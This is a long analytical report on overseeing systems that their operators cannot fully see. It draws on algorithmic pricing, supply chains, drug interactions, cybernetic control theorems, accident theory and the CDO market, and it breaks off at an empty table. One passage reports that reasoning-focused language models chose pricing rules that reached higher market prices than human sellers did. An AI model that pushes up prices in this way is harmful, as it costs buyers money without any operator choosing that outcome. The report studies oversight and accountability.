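# Governing systems whose operators cannot see the full scope of what they have built

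## What it means for an operator not to see its own system

Companies and governments run many systems that no single person can describe in full. A large bank holds contracts across many subsidiaries and databases. A stock market brings together trading programs whose owners never consult one another, and a social network ranks what its users see with a formula that many teams have changed. AI developers now run groups of programs that plan and carry out work on their own. Someone still has to answer for what these systems do, usually while seeing only part of them.

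A bookselling mishap shows the difficulty on a small scale. In April 2011, two Amazon sellers, profnath and bordeebook, each offered a new copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on developmental biology by Peter Lawrence. Used copies started at $35.54, while the cheaper new copy cost $1,730,045.91. In *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, the evolutionary biologist Michael Eisen described checking the page repeatedly until he worked out the pricing pattern.

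Once a day profnath's program set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Some hours later bordeebook's program set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's new one. Multiplied together, the two factors give 1.268429, so each full round raised both prices by about 26.8 per cent, and they doubled roughly every three rounds. A starting price P becomes P × 1.268429ⁿ after n rounds. A book that starts at $100 reaches about $1,078 after ten rounds and $11,600 after twenty, and first passes $1 million in the thirty-ninth, at about $1,065,000.

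The formula closely fits the real episode. When Eisen's laboratory first saw the listing, bordeebook's price must have been about $2.2 million, and ten rounds of growth from there would bring it within fifty dollars of its 18 April peak of $23,698,655.93. The next day profnath's price fell to $106.23 and bordeebook's followed to $134.97, again 1.270589 times as much. According to CNN's *A Flash Crash On Amazon?* (2011), the new book was priced at $976.98 the following Monday, and Eisen thought the climb had begun again.

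Neither rule looks foolish on its own. A seller who wants to be the cheapest can undercut the nearest rival by a fraction of a per cent. Bordeebook's rule of pricing above its rival is odder. Eisen guessed that bordeebook did not own the book and relied on its better customer ratings to attract an order, so it needed a margin to cover buying a copy elsewhere. He inferred both motives from the prices, and neither seller answered CNN's questions. Against a rival whose price was fixed, either program would have made one adjustment and stopped. Together they kept raising prices because the product of their two factors was above 1, and each seller presumably knew only its own factor. With profnath's factor at 0.9983, any mark-up by bordeebook above about 0.17 per cent would have made both prices rise without limit, and any smaller one would have made them fall slowly.

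Victor Rosenman, whose company Feedvisor sold pricing software to Amazon merchants, told CNN that a ceiling on the price would have prevented the episode, and he called the lack of one "a very basic mistake". A ceiling would have kept the price out of the millions, but it does less to control how two programs affect each other's prices below it. In *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes*, Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues (2026) had people build pricing rules on a dashboard modelled on commercial tools, with a minimum price of 2 and a maximum of 10. Even with only nine possible prices, the dashboard allowed 67,068 distinct strategies, and the researchers used a computer to check all of the roughly 4.5 billion combinations for stable pairings. Most of the design features they tried, such as a warning against price wars, raised market prices within these limits. When large language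 models (AI systems trained on text) chose the rules instead, under the same limits, the models built for step-by-step reasoning reached substantially higher prices than the human sellers had.

### Operators, overseers and objectives

An *operator* is the organisation that builds or runs a system and answers for it. Each bookseller operated a pricing program, and Amazon operated the marketplace where the two programs interacted. An *overseer* is a regulator, an auditor, or a team inside the operator that is responsible for keeping a system within bounds. Nothing in the accounts of the fly book suggests that anyone was responsible for overseeing the two programs together.

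A *narrow objective* is a single measurable goal that a person, team or program is rewarded for meeting, such as clicks, sales volume or a test score. Keeping a price a fraction of a per cent below the nearest rival's is a very narrow objective. Such objectives often appeal because they can be followed without judgement, which a seller with thousands of titles needs.

An *AI agent* is a program built on an AI model that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line. The owner of a one-line pricing rule like profnath's can read it and know what it will do at any rival price. But an agent chooses its next step as it goes, so its owner can know the instructions word for word and still have a poor idea of what it will do.

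### Four ways of not seeing

This report uses its own classification of four ways an operator can fail to see its system. With *missing records*, nobody collected the facts, or nobody can connect them. With an *opaque component*, the operator can observe what goes into a part and what comes out, but cannot read the workings in between. With an *unforeseen interaction*, the operator understands every part but fails to anticipate what the parts do together. With *knowledge not passed on*, someone in the organisation knew, but those who could act did not know or did not act. Everyday examples are enough to tell the four apart, though W. Ross Ashby, a founder of cybernetics, and Charles Perrow, a sociologist of accidents, built general theories of why control fails.

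Walmart's search for the source of a packet of sliced mangoes shows how an operator can lack records of its own system. Frank Yiannas, then the company's head of food safety, bought the packet at a nearby store and asked his team to find the farm it came from. According to LF Decentralized Trust, which promotes the software Walmart later used, the team telephoned and emailed distributors and suppliers. Finding the answer took six days, 18 hours and 26 minutes, according to Medical Xpress (2018). The facts evidently existed but were scattered among the firms along the supply chain. Once Walmart and its suppliers had entered them in a shared digital ledger, a demonstration traced a packet to two farms in Mexico in 2.2 seconds, as Supermarket News reported. The comparison slightly overstates the ledger's advantage, because the 2.2 seconds exclude the work of recording and connecting the facts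 beforehand, which the remedy requires.

People take tens of billions of doses a year of paracetamol, the painkiller that Americans call acetaminophen, but Nicolas, Leoni and colleagues (2026) write in *Paracetamol* that its mechanism of action "remains incompletely defined". One hypothesis was that the drug blocks an enzyme called COX-3, but later work largely failed to confirm that the enzyme matters in humans. In the current account, a by-product of the drug acts on several signalling pathways in the brain, but researchers have not yet reduced this to a single target confirmed in people. Medicine has managed the drug without settling its mechanism. Trials measure its effects on pain and fever, and regulators limit the dose and print warnings. The US Food and Drug Administration, for instance, capped the paracetamol in each unit of a prescription combination drug at 325 milligrams because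 overdoses were causing severe liver damage.

Researchers discovered by accident that grapefruit juice interacts with medicines. In 1989 they were testing whether alcohol affected felodipine, a drug for high blood pressure, and used the juice to hide the taste of the alcohol. Felodipine levels in the blood rose higher than expected, and the juice turned out to be responsible. In a follow-up on a single volunteer, the level was more than five times what it was with water, according to *Drug Bioavailability Enhancing Agents of Natural Origin*. The juice blocks an enzyme in the gut that breaks down many medicines. *Hazardous Interactions Between Food, Herbs, and Drugs* (Bukowska, Grzegorowska and colleagues, 2025) lists about 85 drugs that the juice affects and cites a database of 3,430,062 potential interactions between foods and drugs, far too many to run a clinical trial on each. The workable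 remedies are to test the most likely combinations, monitor the whole system for unexpected effects, and set limits that apply whatever the cause, as a price ceiling does.

In one case of knowledge not being passed on, a 76-year-old woman went to an English emergency department with chest pain, and doctors treated her for a heart attack. Twelve days after her chest X-ray, when she had already gone home, a radiology report identified a possible lung cancer. The hospital sent a letter and an email to her heart team and copied the letter to her general practitioner. The letters never reached their readers, and nobody acted on the email, which did arrive. Three months later her general practitioner found the report while looking into new symptoms, and the woman died within months. HSIB's *Failures in communication or follow-up of unexpected significant radiological findings*, an investigation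 by England's healthcare safety body of the time, recommended monitored acknowledgement, in which the receiving doctor confirms the finding as a separate, deliberate act and someone checks that the confirmation arrives. The investigators found that a read receipt is too weak for this, and that even an acknowledgement does not guarantee action. Cases of this kind are common. A review of American studies, cited in *‘I guess I’ll wait to hear’*, a study of blood-test results in primary care, found that between 6.8 and 62 per cent of laboratory tests received no follow-up. The width of that range partly reflects how hard these failures are to count.

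A remedy for one kind of blindness does not work well for another. A ledger as complete as Walmart's could have listed felodipine and grapefruit juice side by side without showing that one affected the other. A full account of how paracetamol works would not have helped the X-ray report reach a doctor who would act on it. Monitored acknowledgement only helps when somebody has something to report, and profnath and bordeebook could not have warned each other about a product of two factors when each had only one of them. An operator that misidentifies its kind of blindness can therefore spend heavily and see no better. The most common version of this mistake is probably to collect more data after every failure, which helps with tracing mangoes but not much with the other problems.

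### Unable to look, or not looking

The four ways describe what kept an operator from knowing the facts, but not whether the operator could have removed the obstacle and chose not to. The two questions are easy to confuse because an organisation that didn't check will often claim afterwards that it had no way of knowing.

The fly book case falls partly on each side. Neither seller could have known the other's rule in advance. However, both prices were on a public page, and Eisen, a biologist with no access to either program, worked out both factors by watching it. He wrote that the sellers were "clearly not paying careful attention". But Rosenman told CNN that a seller with more than a hundred items cannot watch every price by hand, and one of these two had collected 125,000 customer ratings in a year. The sellers perhaps could not have checked every title daily, but they could have set a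 price ceiling once.

Ignorance about paracetamol is also of two kinds. Researchers have been unable to establish how the drug works despite decades of study. But an ordinary trial can test whether it relieves back pain, and doctors recommended it for decades before anyone ran a large one. In 2014, that trial found that paracetamol did no better than a placebo for acute low back pain. Nicolas and colleagues attribute much of the delay to the drug's reputation for being effective and safe, because of which few people saw a reason to check.

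An overseer can fail to look as easily as an operator can. In 2007 a national safety agency warned English hospitals that their system for sending out imaging reports was unreliable. More than a decade later, HSIB found that inspections by the Care Quality Commission, which regulates those hospitals, did not check whether they had a monitored acknowledgement system. This shows that the inspectors did not look, but not that anyone decided against looking, which is usually hard to prove because such a decision tends to leave few written records.

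An operator's motive can help explain why it did not examine its system. Hillenbrand and colleagues point out that a platform that takes a commission on sales gains from higher prices, and such a platform has little reason to study how its sellers' pricing rules interact. This incentive proves nothing by itself, but it justifies asking harder questions. More useful evidence includes how much money and effort a check would have taken at the time, whether the operator had already been warned, and whether anyone asked for a check and was refused.

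The cost of seeing a system also depends on what its operator is prepared to demand. For years tracing food was, as Yiannas told Fortune (2018), "a paper-trail exercise that sometimes runs dry", and Walmart could not have done much better on any given day. Then the company asked its direct suppliers of leafy greens to join the shared ledger by 31 January 2019. Walmart had been unable to see its supply chain at least partly because it had never required the records.

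## Why narrow goals can produce systems nobody fully understands

Walmart cured much of its blindness by demanding records. Other systems may stay partly dark even to an operator that demands everything, because their behaviour comes from parts that different people built for different purposes. The argument for this has four premises and a conclusion:

1. People build the parts of a system to meet narrow objectives.
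2. The parts affect one another.
3. The possible interactions far outnumber the parts.
4. Studying the whole is nobody's job.
5. So the system behaves in ways that no designer chose or foresaw.

The two booksellers' pricing programs fit every line of the argument, but two programs are easy to analyse once someone looks. The argument matters more for markets, companies and groups of programs with thousands of parts. It draws on economics, the sociology of accidents and cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. Some parts of it are mathematical proofs, and others are closer to informed guesses.

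### Why people work to narrow goals

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek gave the classic explanation of why nobody can simply direct an economy from the centre. He argued that the necessary knowledge is scattered among millions of people, and that much of it concerns passing circumstances, such as a ship about to sail half empty. In his main example, the price of tin rises because a source has disappeared or someone has found a new use for the metal, and users everywhere economise on it without knowing which happened.

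*Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences* (Danzig, 2022) describes how markets, bureaucracies and computers all reduce reality to narrow inputs. Markets use prices, bureaucracies use entries in forms, and computers use bits. By finding patterns in these inputs, all three can process far more information than a person could, but they miss whatever the inputs leave out.

Companies face the same choice when they delegate. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes a delivery company that cannot steer its drivers minute by minute, so it offers them a bonus for reaching a delivery target. Drivers with more freedom cope better with closed roads and bad weather, but they also have more room to work against the company's aims. Rules and targets reduce that risk but also remove some flexibility. A punctuality bonus doesn't account for fuel,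 wear on the truck or the loading staff's time, so a driver can raise these costs for other people without affecting the bonus.

Hayek admired the coordination that prices achieve, and an organisation of any size would probably stop working if everyone in it had to consider everything. The first premise therefore doesn't imply that managers are foolish. Narrow goals become a problem when they leave out large effects that nobody else is watching for.

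### How interactions multiply

Twenty parts can form 190 pairs and 1,048,555 combinations of two or more parts. A tester who checked one combination a second would finish the pairs in just over three minutes and all the combinations in about twelve days. With forty parts, the pairs would take thirteen minutes and all the combinations about 35,000 years.

The practical difficulty is smaller than these figures suggest, because most combinations of parts in most systems do nothing of interest together. But nobody can test every combination, so people naturally test the ones that look likely to matter, and a blood-pressure drug taken with grapefruit juice did not look like one of them. Hayek argued more generally in *The Theory of Complex Phenomena* (1964) that where very many variables interact, science can often explain the principle on which a system works and predict the general pattern of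 its behaviour, but not particular events.

Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984) proposes two properties for identifying dangerous systems. *Interactive complexity* means that parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned or can readily observe. *Tight coupling* means that processes follow each other so quickly or rigidly that people have no time to step in. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm another is interactively complex, because a fault at one stage can appear somewhere unexpected. A dam has simpler interactions but is tightly coupled, so engineers may understand what has failed and still be unable to keep the failure from spreading. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so people usually have time to respond when something unexpected happens.

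Perrow developed the theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, which had both properties. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. The operators thought the valve had closed because of a control room light, which showed only that the signal to close it had been sent. Believing the reactor held too much water, they cut back the emergency supply. Psych Safety's *Normal Accidents*, a summary of the book, explains that such failures were each trivial and had a backup. Perrow called this kind of accident *normal* because it follows from how the system is put together, even if it happens very rarely. He also thought that such systems make contradictory demands on their managers, because unexpected interactions require people on the spot to use their own judgement, while tight coupling requires strict central procedures.

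In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who named cybernetics, discussed a draughts program that had learned to beat the man who wrote it. He argued that people could understand such a machine in principle, but that it worked so fast that they might do so only long after it had finished its task. If its owners could not interfere once it had started, they had to be quite sure beforehand that they had given it the purpose they really wanted. That is hard to do with a narrow objective, which seldom covers everything the owner wants.

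Engineers' two standard defences against unwanted interactions are to make a system *modular*, so that its parts interact only at a few fixed points, and to add *redundancy*, meaning spares that take over when something fails. Both work best when the parts don't change. The separate branches of the US government are modules of a sort, but over time each has found ways to act beyond its original bounds. Redundancy can also frustrate deliberate changes. A city with many parallel streets can cope with losing one, but for the same reason a planner who closes a street to reduce traffic may only move the cars to the next.

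Safety devices also add parts, and with them new interactions. Perrow argued that more warnings and safeguards can create new kinds of accident, and his publisher cites Chernobyl, where tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown. Modules and spares can still be useful. The US government, for example, might have seen worse abuses without separate branches. But even with both defences, someone still needs to study how the parts behave together.

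### How many responses an overseer needs

Suppose a caretaker wants to keep a room at 20 °C and has a heater with three settings. The table gives the room's temperature in °C for each kind of weather.

| Weather | Heater off | Low (+4) | High (+8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 20 | 24 | 28 |
| Cool | 16 | 20 | 24 |
| Cold | 12 | 16 | 20 |
| Freezing | 8 | 12 | 16 |

The caretaker can reach 20 °C in mild, cool and cold weather by setting the dial to off, low and high respectively. In freezing weather, the best the caretaker can do is 16 °C. If the caretaker never touched the dial, there would be four different temperatures over the year. With the three settings, the caretaker can reduce that to two, and only a fourth setting that adds 12 °C would make it possible to reduce it to one.

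Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, proved the rule behind this. *Variety* is the number of distinct states a system can be in, or of distinct responses an overseer can make. No temperature appears twice in any column of the table, because with the heater on a fixed setting every change in the weather changes the room. A given temperature can therefore cover at most one row per column. With r disturbances and c responses, at least r/c different outcomes must occur, which here means 4/3, or two in whole numbers. On a logarithmic scale the division becomes a subtraction:

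V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses)

Each V is the logarithm of a variety. In bits (logarithms to base 2), the right-hand side for the heater is 2 − 1.585 = 0.415, the logarithm of 4/3. With four settings it falls to zero, and a single outcome becomes possible. This is the *law of requisite variety*. Ashby wrote that it "owes nothing to experiment", because it concerns which arrangements are possible in a rectangular table, and no invention can change that.

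Ashby's law sets a minimum and does not guarantee a good result. A caretaker with only the off and low settings could hold the room to two temperatures, 20 °C and 12 °C, by turning the heater off in cold weather and on in freezing weather. That is the smallest possible number of outcomes, but the tenants would be very unhappy with it. A response also counts only if the overseer will use it. Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system can do, its intrinsic variety, from what it will do, its effective variety, and argue that Ashby's law applies to effective variety. If a regulator would never dare to use its power to suspend trading, that power adds nothing to its effective variety.

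Ashby also treated an overseer as a channel for information, and he illustrated this with an exercise about a general. The general faces ten enemy divisions, each of which can manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day, or ten million in all. His ten signallers each send 60 letters a minute for eight hours, at two bits a letter, so he receives 576,000 bits a day, under 6 per cent of what he faces. In a second version, he has complete intelligence but can dictate orders at only 500 bits a minute for twelve hours, or 360,000 bits a day, so he still falls short. Likewise, an overseer that already receives more warnings than it can act on would fall short even if it could see everything.

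An overseer can manage with fewer responses if something absorbs the disturbances first. Suppose thick insulation keeps the unheated room at 20 °C in mild or cool weather and at 16 °C in cold or freezing weather. Each temperature now appears twice in every column. Ashby showed that when each outcome appears k times in a column, the minimum variety of outcomes falls by a further log k, which is one bit here. Two heater settings, off and low, are then enough to keep the room at 20 °C in all weathers. The insulation is passive protection, as is a price ceiling on a bookselling site. Ashby compared passive protection to a tortoise's shell, and active regulation to a fencer without armour who has to watch every move.

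Many people who quote the law of requisite variety forget that passive protection, such as a shell, can absorb disturbances. In Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety*, Francis Heylighen and Cliff Joslyn reject the popular version of the law, in which a controller always needs at least as much variety as the disturbances it meets. Their counterexample is a bacterium that can only increase or decrease its random movement, yet finds food and avoids poisons in a complicated environment. The law is also hard to apply in practice, because nobody can list every disturbance and response for a bank or a stock market. Berrisford (2019), in *Ashby's law of requisite variety*, suggests that applying it to institutions is "more art than science". That seems right where people use the law as a formula, but it still gives a reason to doubt that a small oversight team with three possible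 responses can keep a large, changeable system steady unless the system's design absorbs most of the shocks.

### How much an overseer has to understand

Ashby's law requires an overseer to have enough different responses, which it could in principle have without understanding anything. A later theorem seems to close that gap. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) claims that anyone who wants to control a complex system must build a model of it. If the title were accurate, an operator that could not describe its system could not control it either.

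They measured success by the *entropy* of the outcomes, which is lowest when the outcomes are most predictable, and called a regulator optimal if it made this entropy as low as possible. If an optimal regulator uses more than one response to the same state of the system, those responses must all lead to the same outcome. Otherwise, it could lower the entropy by shifting towards whichever outcome is already more common overall. It can therefore drop all but one response for each state without raising the entropy, which leaves a rule that assigns one response to each state.

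That rule is all the theorem means by a "model". A card taped to the heater that reads "mild: off, cool: low, cold or freezing: high" would qualify, even if its user knew nothing about heat. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, notes that a regulator that copied the system's state as its output would also count as a model, and that the proof assumes the regulator knows that state perfectly. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, add that the theorem's title is an overstatement even under this definition, because the proof covers only the simplest of the optimal regulators. Conant and Ashby partly conceded the point, writing that the available definitions were so loose that it might seem "one could make practically any assertion one likes".

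Later authors have tried to repair the result. Virgo and colleagues proved that an observer can interpret any system that succeeds at regulation as having beliefs about its environment and updating them. But the beliefs may be trivial, and they belong to the observer's interpretation as much as to the system. Wentworth's repair is more relevant in practice. He considered a regulator that receives information in two rounds and finds out which of many different tasks it faces only in the second. It must store what it learned in the first round as compactly as possible. If the tasks are varied enough, the best such regulator must store the full set of probabilities that the early information supports, which is a model in the ordinary sense.

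An overseer with one fixed task can therefore work from a card of instructions, but one who may have to answer questions nobody has thought of yet needs something closer to understanding. Chin and colleagues cite Conant and Ashby's 1970 theorem to support the view that a decision-maker must have a good model of its environment, including every feature needed for control. Conant and Ashby did not prove this, though it may be good advice for most overseers.

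### Who studies the whole

The fourth premise is about jobs and pay. A depot manager with a loading target gains little by working out the effect of fast loading on the drivers, because most of the benefit would go to other departments. In a market, the benefit would go to competitors. People sometimes defend the premise with a different claim, that nobody could study the whole. Hayek's argument supports that claim for economies, where much of the relevant knowledge is local and out of date before anyone could collect it.

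Management writers in the cybernetic tradition attribute this lack of understanding to a necessary job being left unfilled. The economist Dan Davies draws on the consultant Stafford Beer's ideas in *The Unaccountability Machine*. According to a review in Project Syndicate, Davies argues that a viable organisation needs people to coordinate its present work, look ahead and keep it true to its purpose, as well as people to do the work. In his example of an Elton John tribute band, the conductor, the tour manager and the artistic director do jobs that the musicians cannot do while playing.

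Often someone does study the whole system. Banks employ risk managers, and drug regulators collect reports of side effects from whole populations. A more defensible claim is that these people tend to have less money, information or authority than those who change the parts. Whether that is true of a given operator depends on its budget and organisation chart, so it has to be checked case by case.

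### Whether complexity can be measured

In *The limits of normal accident theory*, the sociologist Andrew Hopkins argues that Perrow's theory applies to only a very small category of accidents, that its concepts are too vague to show which accidents those are, and that it appears to be wrong in some crucial respects. He says that later attempts to widen the theory by adding ideas about power and interest groups replaced it instead of extending it.

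Much of the criticism of Perrow's theory is hard to rebut. He placed dams, universities and chemical plants on his chart of complexity and coupling by judgement, without a scale. His test for a system accident is whether the designers had anticipated how failures would interact, and often nobody can tell until there has been an accident to investigate. He made no claim about how often such accidents happen, so a long run without one would not count against his theory. He did accept that better organisation and technology had made air traffic control less complex and less tightly coupled, so both properties can change with effort.

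At least one researcher has tried to supply the missing measurements. In *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems*, Sammarco (2005) accepted that the theory had imprecise definitions and no way to quantify complexity, and recast it in engineering terms for the computer systems used in mining and other industries. A measure designed for those systems does not help much in comparing a university with a dam. However, the argument from narrow goals does not need Perrow's chart, because it requires only that the people who design the parts miss some interactions. It does have to drop the word "inevitable", because nobody has shown that the word is justified.

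### Organisations that rarely fail

While Perrow was explaining why accidents happen, a Berkeley group including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin asked why some organisations that do dangerous work have so few. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power. On carriers they found constant training, several people checking the same thing, and authority that passed in a crisis to whoever knew most about the problem. Even a junior sailor could stop a landing. According to *Normal Accidents* (2019), a note on the US government patient-safety site AHRQ PSNet, writers on health care cite this *high-reliability* school more often than they cite Perrow.

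The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two schools in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. He found a long series of near misses, even though the case seemed to favour the Berkeley group because the armed forces had money, discipline and every reason to be careful, and no weapon had ever gone off by accident. Some of the near misses began with safety measures. In 1968 a bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near the early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland. It was there to watch the radar station so that commanders could tell whether a sudden loss of contact meant an attack or a broken cable. If one of the bombs had detonated and destroyed the station, commanders would have lost contact with the radar and the bomber at the same time, just as they would in an attack.

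Sagan concluded that the evidence favored Perrow. His history shows that redundancy can create hazards and that a good safety record can conceal a lot of luck. It is weaker as a comparison of the two theories, because an admirer of the armed forces could describe the same near misses as errors caught in time. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability*, a system safety paper with many aerospace examples, finds both schools limited and calls Perrow's "unnecessarily pessimistic".

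High-reliability research is stronger evidence against the word "inevitable" than against the argument's premises. Aircraft carriers and control centres pay many people to watch how the parts fit together and give them the authority to stop work. The fourth premise is false there, so their good records are roughly what the argument would predict. This oversight is also expensive, and the Berkeley studies give little reason to expect the same care from an operator that earns nothing from it.

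### Governing without understanding

An objection that is harder to answer is that people govern many things they do not understand, including paracetamol. Stock exchanges publish accounts and disclosures, but they do not explain tomorrow's prices. Danzig thinks this is right, and writes that if the workings of markets were predictable, "we wouldn't need them". On this view, the fact that nobody fully understands a system might be no more worrying than the fact that nobody can forecast share prices.

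Ashby imagined a buyer choosing between two water-baths by testing each for a day against similar disturbances and comparing their temperature records. The better bath is the one whose record shows no trace of the draughts and cold water it met, so the buyer can choose without opening either. According to Psych Safety's summary, *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby's book also covers systems that are too large for anyone to specify fully but must still be regulated.

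The objection defeats any argument that goes directly from "nobody understands it" to "nobody can govern it". But the water-bath test relies on the buyer knowing which outcome matters, being able to measure it and repeat the test, and losing no more than a day if a bath fails. Paracetamol meets these conditions fairly well, because patients take it one at a time. A system that acts on everyone at once and faster than its overseers can react meets few of them, which was Wiener's concern. Danzig adds that societies developed their controls on markets and bureaucracies over centuries, as those institutions themselves developed, and that the speed at which machine intelligence spreads and operates will leave societies less time for reflection.

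He suggests treating changing machines more like junior officials, whose superiors keep them on probation, audit their work and widen their responsibilities gradually, than like bridges, which engineers test once and then approve. An operator could do all this without understanding how the machine works inside, but would still need someone who knew what the machine had done.

### Incomprehensibility as an excuse

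In his 2018 paper *The fallacy of inscrutability*, the computer scientist Joshua Kroll disputes the belief that some software is beyond anyone's understanding. He argues that people can always understand software at some useful level, by examining what its makers designed it for or by comparing its inputs with its outputs. Somebody also decided that the system was fit for use, and if they had no grounds for doing so, the fault lies with that decision. In Kroll's view, much of what seems technically mysterious reflects operators' power to keep outsiders from looking.

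Davies describes how an organisation can escape blame without anyone hiding anything. He uses the term *accountability sink* for a place where things are clearly going wrong and there is nobody to blame. An official applies a rule, whoever wrote the rule never sees the case, and the person who suffers has no one to appeal to. The review in Project Syndicate criticises Davies for saying too little about how to repair such systems. His description is still a useful warning that the argument from narrow goals could be used to justify holding nobody responsible.

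Blaming individuals is no better. *The Complexity of Failure* (Dekker, Cilliers and Hofmeyr, 2011) cites an analysis of American aviation accidents between 1999 and 2006 in which investigators attributed 96 per cent in large part to the flight crew. This high figure suggests that many investigators stop at the last people who could have prevented the crash and ask less about those who designed the cockpit or set the schedule.

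The argument from narrow goals, carefully stated, does not excuse anyone. It concerns what designers foresaw, and people can be responsible for what they did not foresee if they could have checked for it or set a limit. Each premise also describes a decision, since people set the targets, connected the parts, and chose not to pay anyone to study the result. An operator that cites complexity as an excuse should therefore be able to show who was responsible for watching the whole system and what resources they had.

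### Which steps hold

The count of possible interactions is arithmetic, Ashby's law is a theorem about any table that meets its conditions, and the Conant–Ashby result is a theorem about a very minimal kind of model. None of them describes a real company until someone lists the disturbances it faces and the responses available to it, which people who cite these results rarely do.

The first two premises are empirical and well supported. Large organisations run on narrow targets because they could hardly run on anything else, and parts that share customers, money or machinery affect one another. The strength of these effects varies widely. Perrow's two properties are still a sensible guide to where to look for strong ones, though nobody has a good way to measure either property.

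The fourth premise is the weakest, since many operators do pay people to study the whole system. The inference from the premises to the conclusion is also weak. A million possible interactions produce a surprise only if some of the untested ones matter, and someone else in the organisation may have seen what a designer failed to foresee. An accident that somebody inside had predicted would count against this explanation, because the problem would be that the knowledge was not passed on. If the accident surprised a well-funded team whose job was to watch the whole system, a lack of paid overseers would not explain it, and hiring more might not help much.

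## Banks that could not add up their exposures

Long before the financial crisis of 2008, large banks had loss models, as well as risk managers and regulators whose job was to watch the whole bank, but some banks still could not say how much they stood to lose. In late 2007 Citigroup told US regulators that it had left its top-rated collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), bonds backed by slices of other bonds, out of its calculation of how much capital its trading positions required. The regulators wanted the figure as soon as possible. According to *The Lemon-Squeezing Problem* (Hardie and MacKenzie, 2014), a study based on interviews with 90 people in and around the market, Citigroup had to go back to the individual mortgages, which took "several months".

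*Collateral Damage* (Cordell, Huang and Williams, 2012), a Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia study, reports $420 billion of write-downs on $641 billion of these CDOs, or almost two-thirds of the total.

### From mortgages to CDOs

A bank that lends money for a house receives monthly payments for decades. If it wants its money back sooner, it can sell the loan, along with thousands of others, to a company that exists only to hold them. The company pays for the loans by selling bonds, known as *mortgage-backed securities*, and passes the borrowers' payments on to the bondholders. It sells the bonds in layers, or *tranches*. Holders of the top tranche are paid first and earn the least interest, while holders of the bottom one absorb the first losses and earn the most.

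Arora, Barak, Brunnermeier and colleagues (2011), in *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products*, give the example of a bank that holds 100 mortgages, each of which pays $1 million or, with 10 per cent probability, nothing. The bank sells a senior tranche with a claim to the first $80 million and keeps the rest. The senior tranche loses money only if more than 20 borrowers default, and if defaults are independent, the chance of that is about one in 1,200. At a true default rate of 15 per cent, the chance rises to about one in 15, but the expected loss is still only about $150,000 on $80 million. A buyer can therefore hold the senior tranche without knowing exactly how good the loans are, which is the main economic argument for dividing up the pool.

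The senior tranche's one in 1,200 chance of a loss depends on borrowers defaulting independently. Suppose that 7 per cent of borrowers default in an ordinary year, but that one year in ten brings a slump in which 37 per cent do. The average default rate is still 10 per cent, but the senior tranche now loses money in practically every slump, so its chance of a loss rises to one in ten.

The lower tranches were harder to sell. *The CDO Machine*, a chapter of the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's 2011 report, quotes a Credit Suisse banker who complained that nobody had come forward to buy tranches rated BBB, the lowest investment-grade rating. "So we created the investor", he told a conference. This investor was the CDO, a company that bought BBB tranches from many mortgage-backed securities and sold its own tranches backed by them.

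In the typical structure that Hardie and MacKenzie describe, 81 per cent of a mortgage-backed security had the top rating, AAA, and only 3 per cent was BBB. A CDO then pooled those BBB tranches, and 76 per cent of what it sold was rated AAA. For every $100 million of mortgages, the CDO thus turned $3 million of BBB bonds into about $2.3 million of AAA bonds. The rating agencies justified this by diversification, arguing that if one BBB tranche went bad, another was unlikely to do so at the same time.

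But a BBB tranche in this structure is very thin. Only 1 per cent of the pool sits beneath it, so it starts to lose money when losses on the mortgages pass 1 per cent and has nothing left when they reach 4 per cent. Real deals had further cushions, such as spare interest. A slump that pushed losses past 4 per cent in every pool would therefore wipe out all the BBB tranches, and with them every layer of the CDO, including the AAA ones. A *CDO-squared* was built in the same way from tranches of other CDOs.

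### Who earned what

Lenders and brokers earned fees for making a loan, and a lender that soon sold the loan had much less reason to care whether the borrower kept paying. The FCIC found that the banks that assembled CDOs, the managers who chose the contents, the rating agencies and the insurers all collected fees that rose with the dollar volume sold. On Gemstone 7, a March 2007 deal, Deutsche Bank made $4.7 million and the hedge fund that managed the CDO was due $3.3 million, according to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, a 2011 report by a US Senate subcommittee. Rating agencies had once charged investors for their opinions, but since 1970 the company selling the bond had paid them instead.

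Investors who were first in line to be paid earned surprisingly little interest. Hardie and MacKenzie cite the Dublin unit that brought down the German bank Landesbank Sachsen. In 2005 the unit made a profit of €44.2 million on investments of €8.3 billion, or 0.53 per cent. CDO managers took in at least $1.5 billion between 2003 and 2007, but that was at most 0.23 per cent of the volume they managed. Managers could increase their income far more easily by handling more deals than by studying any one of them.

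These objectives are narrow and ordinary, and most of the people pursuing them did what their contracts required. Chris Ricciardi, former head of Merrill Lynch's CDO desk, told the FCIC that he did not track how CDOs performed after he sold them. Michael Lamont, formerly of Deutsche Bank, said it was not his job to decide whether the rating agencies' models used sound assumptions.

Before CDOs took over, specialist investors bought the riskier tranches of mortgage-backed securities and earned enough to justify going through the electronic records of the loans. Buyers of the safer tranches relied on their work, mostly without paying for it. CDO managers then accepted lower returns and asked for less time for analysis, and the specialists left. According to Hardie and MacKenzie, the time a manager had to analyse a new tranche fell from a week to a day or less, and banks often sold every tranche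 of a new security within four hours.

### Haldane's page count

In a speech of April 2009, Andrew Haldane, the Bank of England's director for financial stability and later an advocate of simpler bank rules, asked how many pages a diligent investor would have to read. Haldane (2009), in *Rethinking the financial network*, used these typical figures:

| Item | Number |
|---|---|
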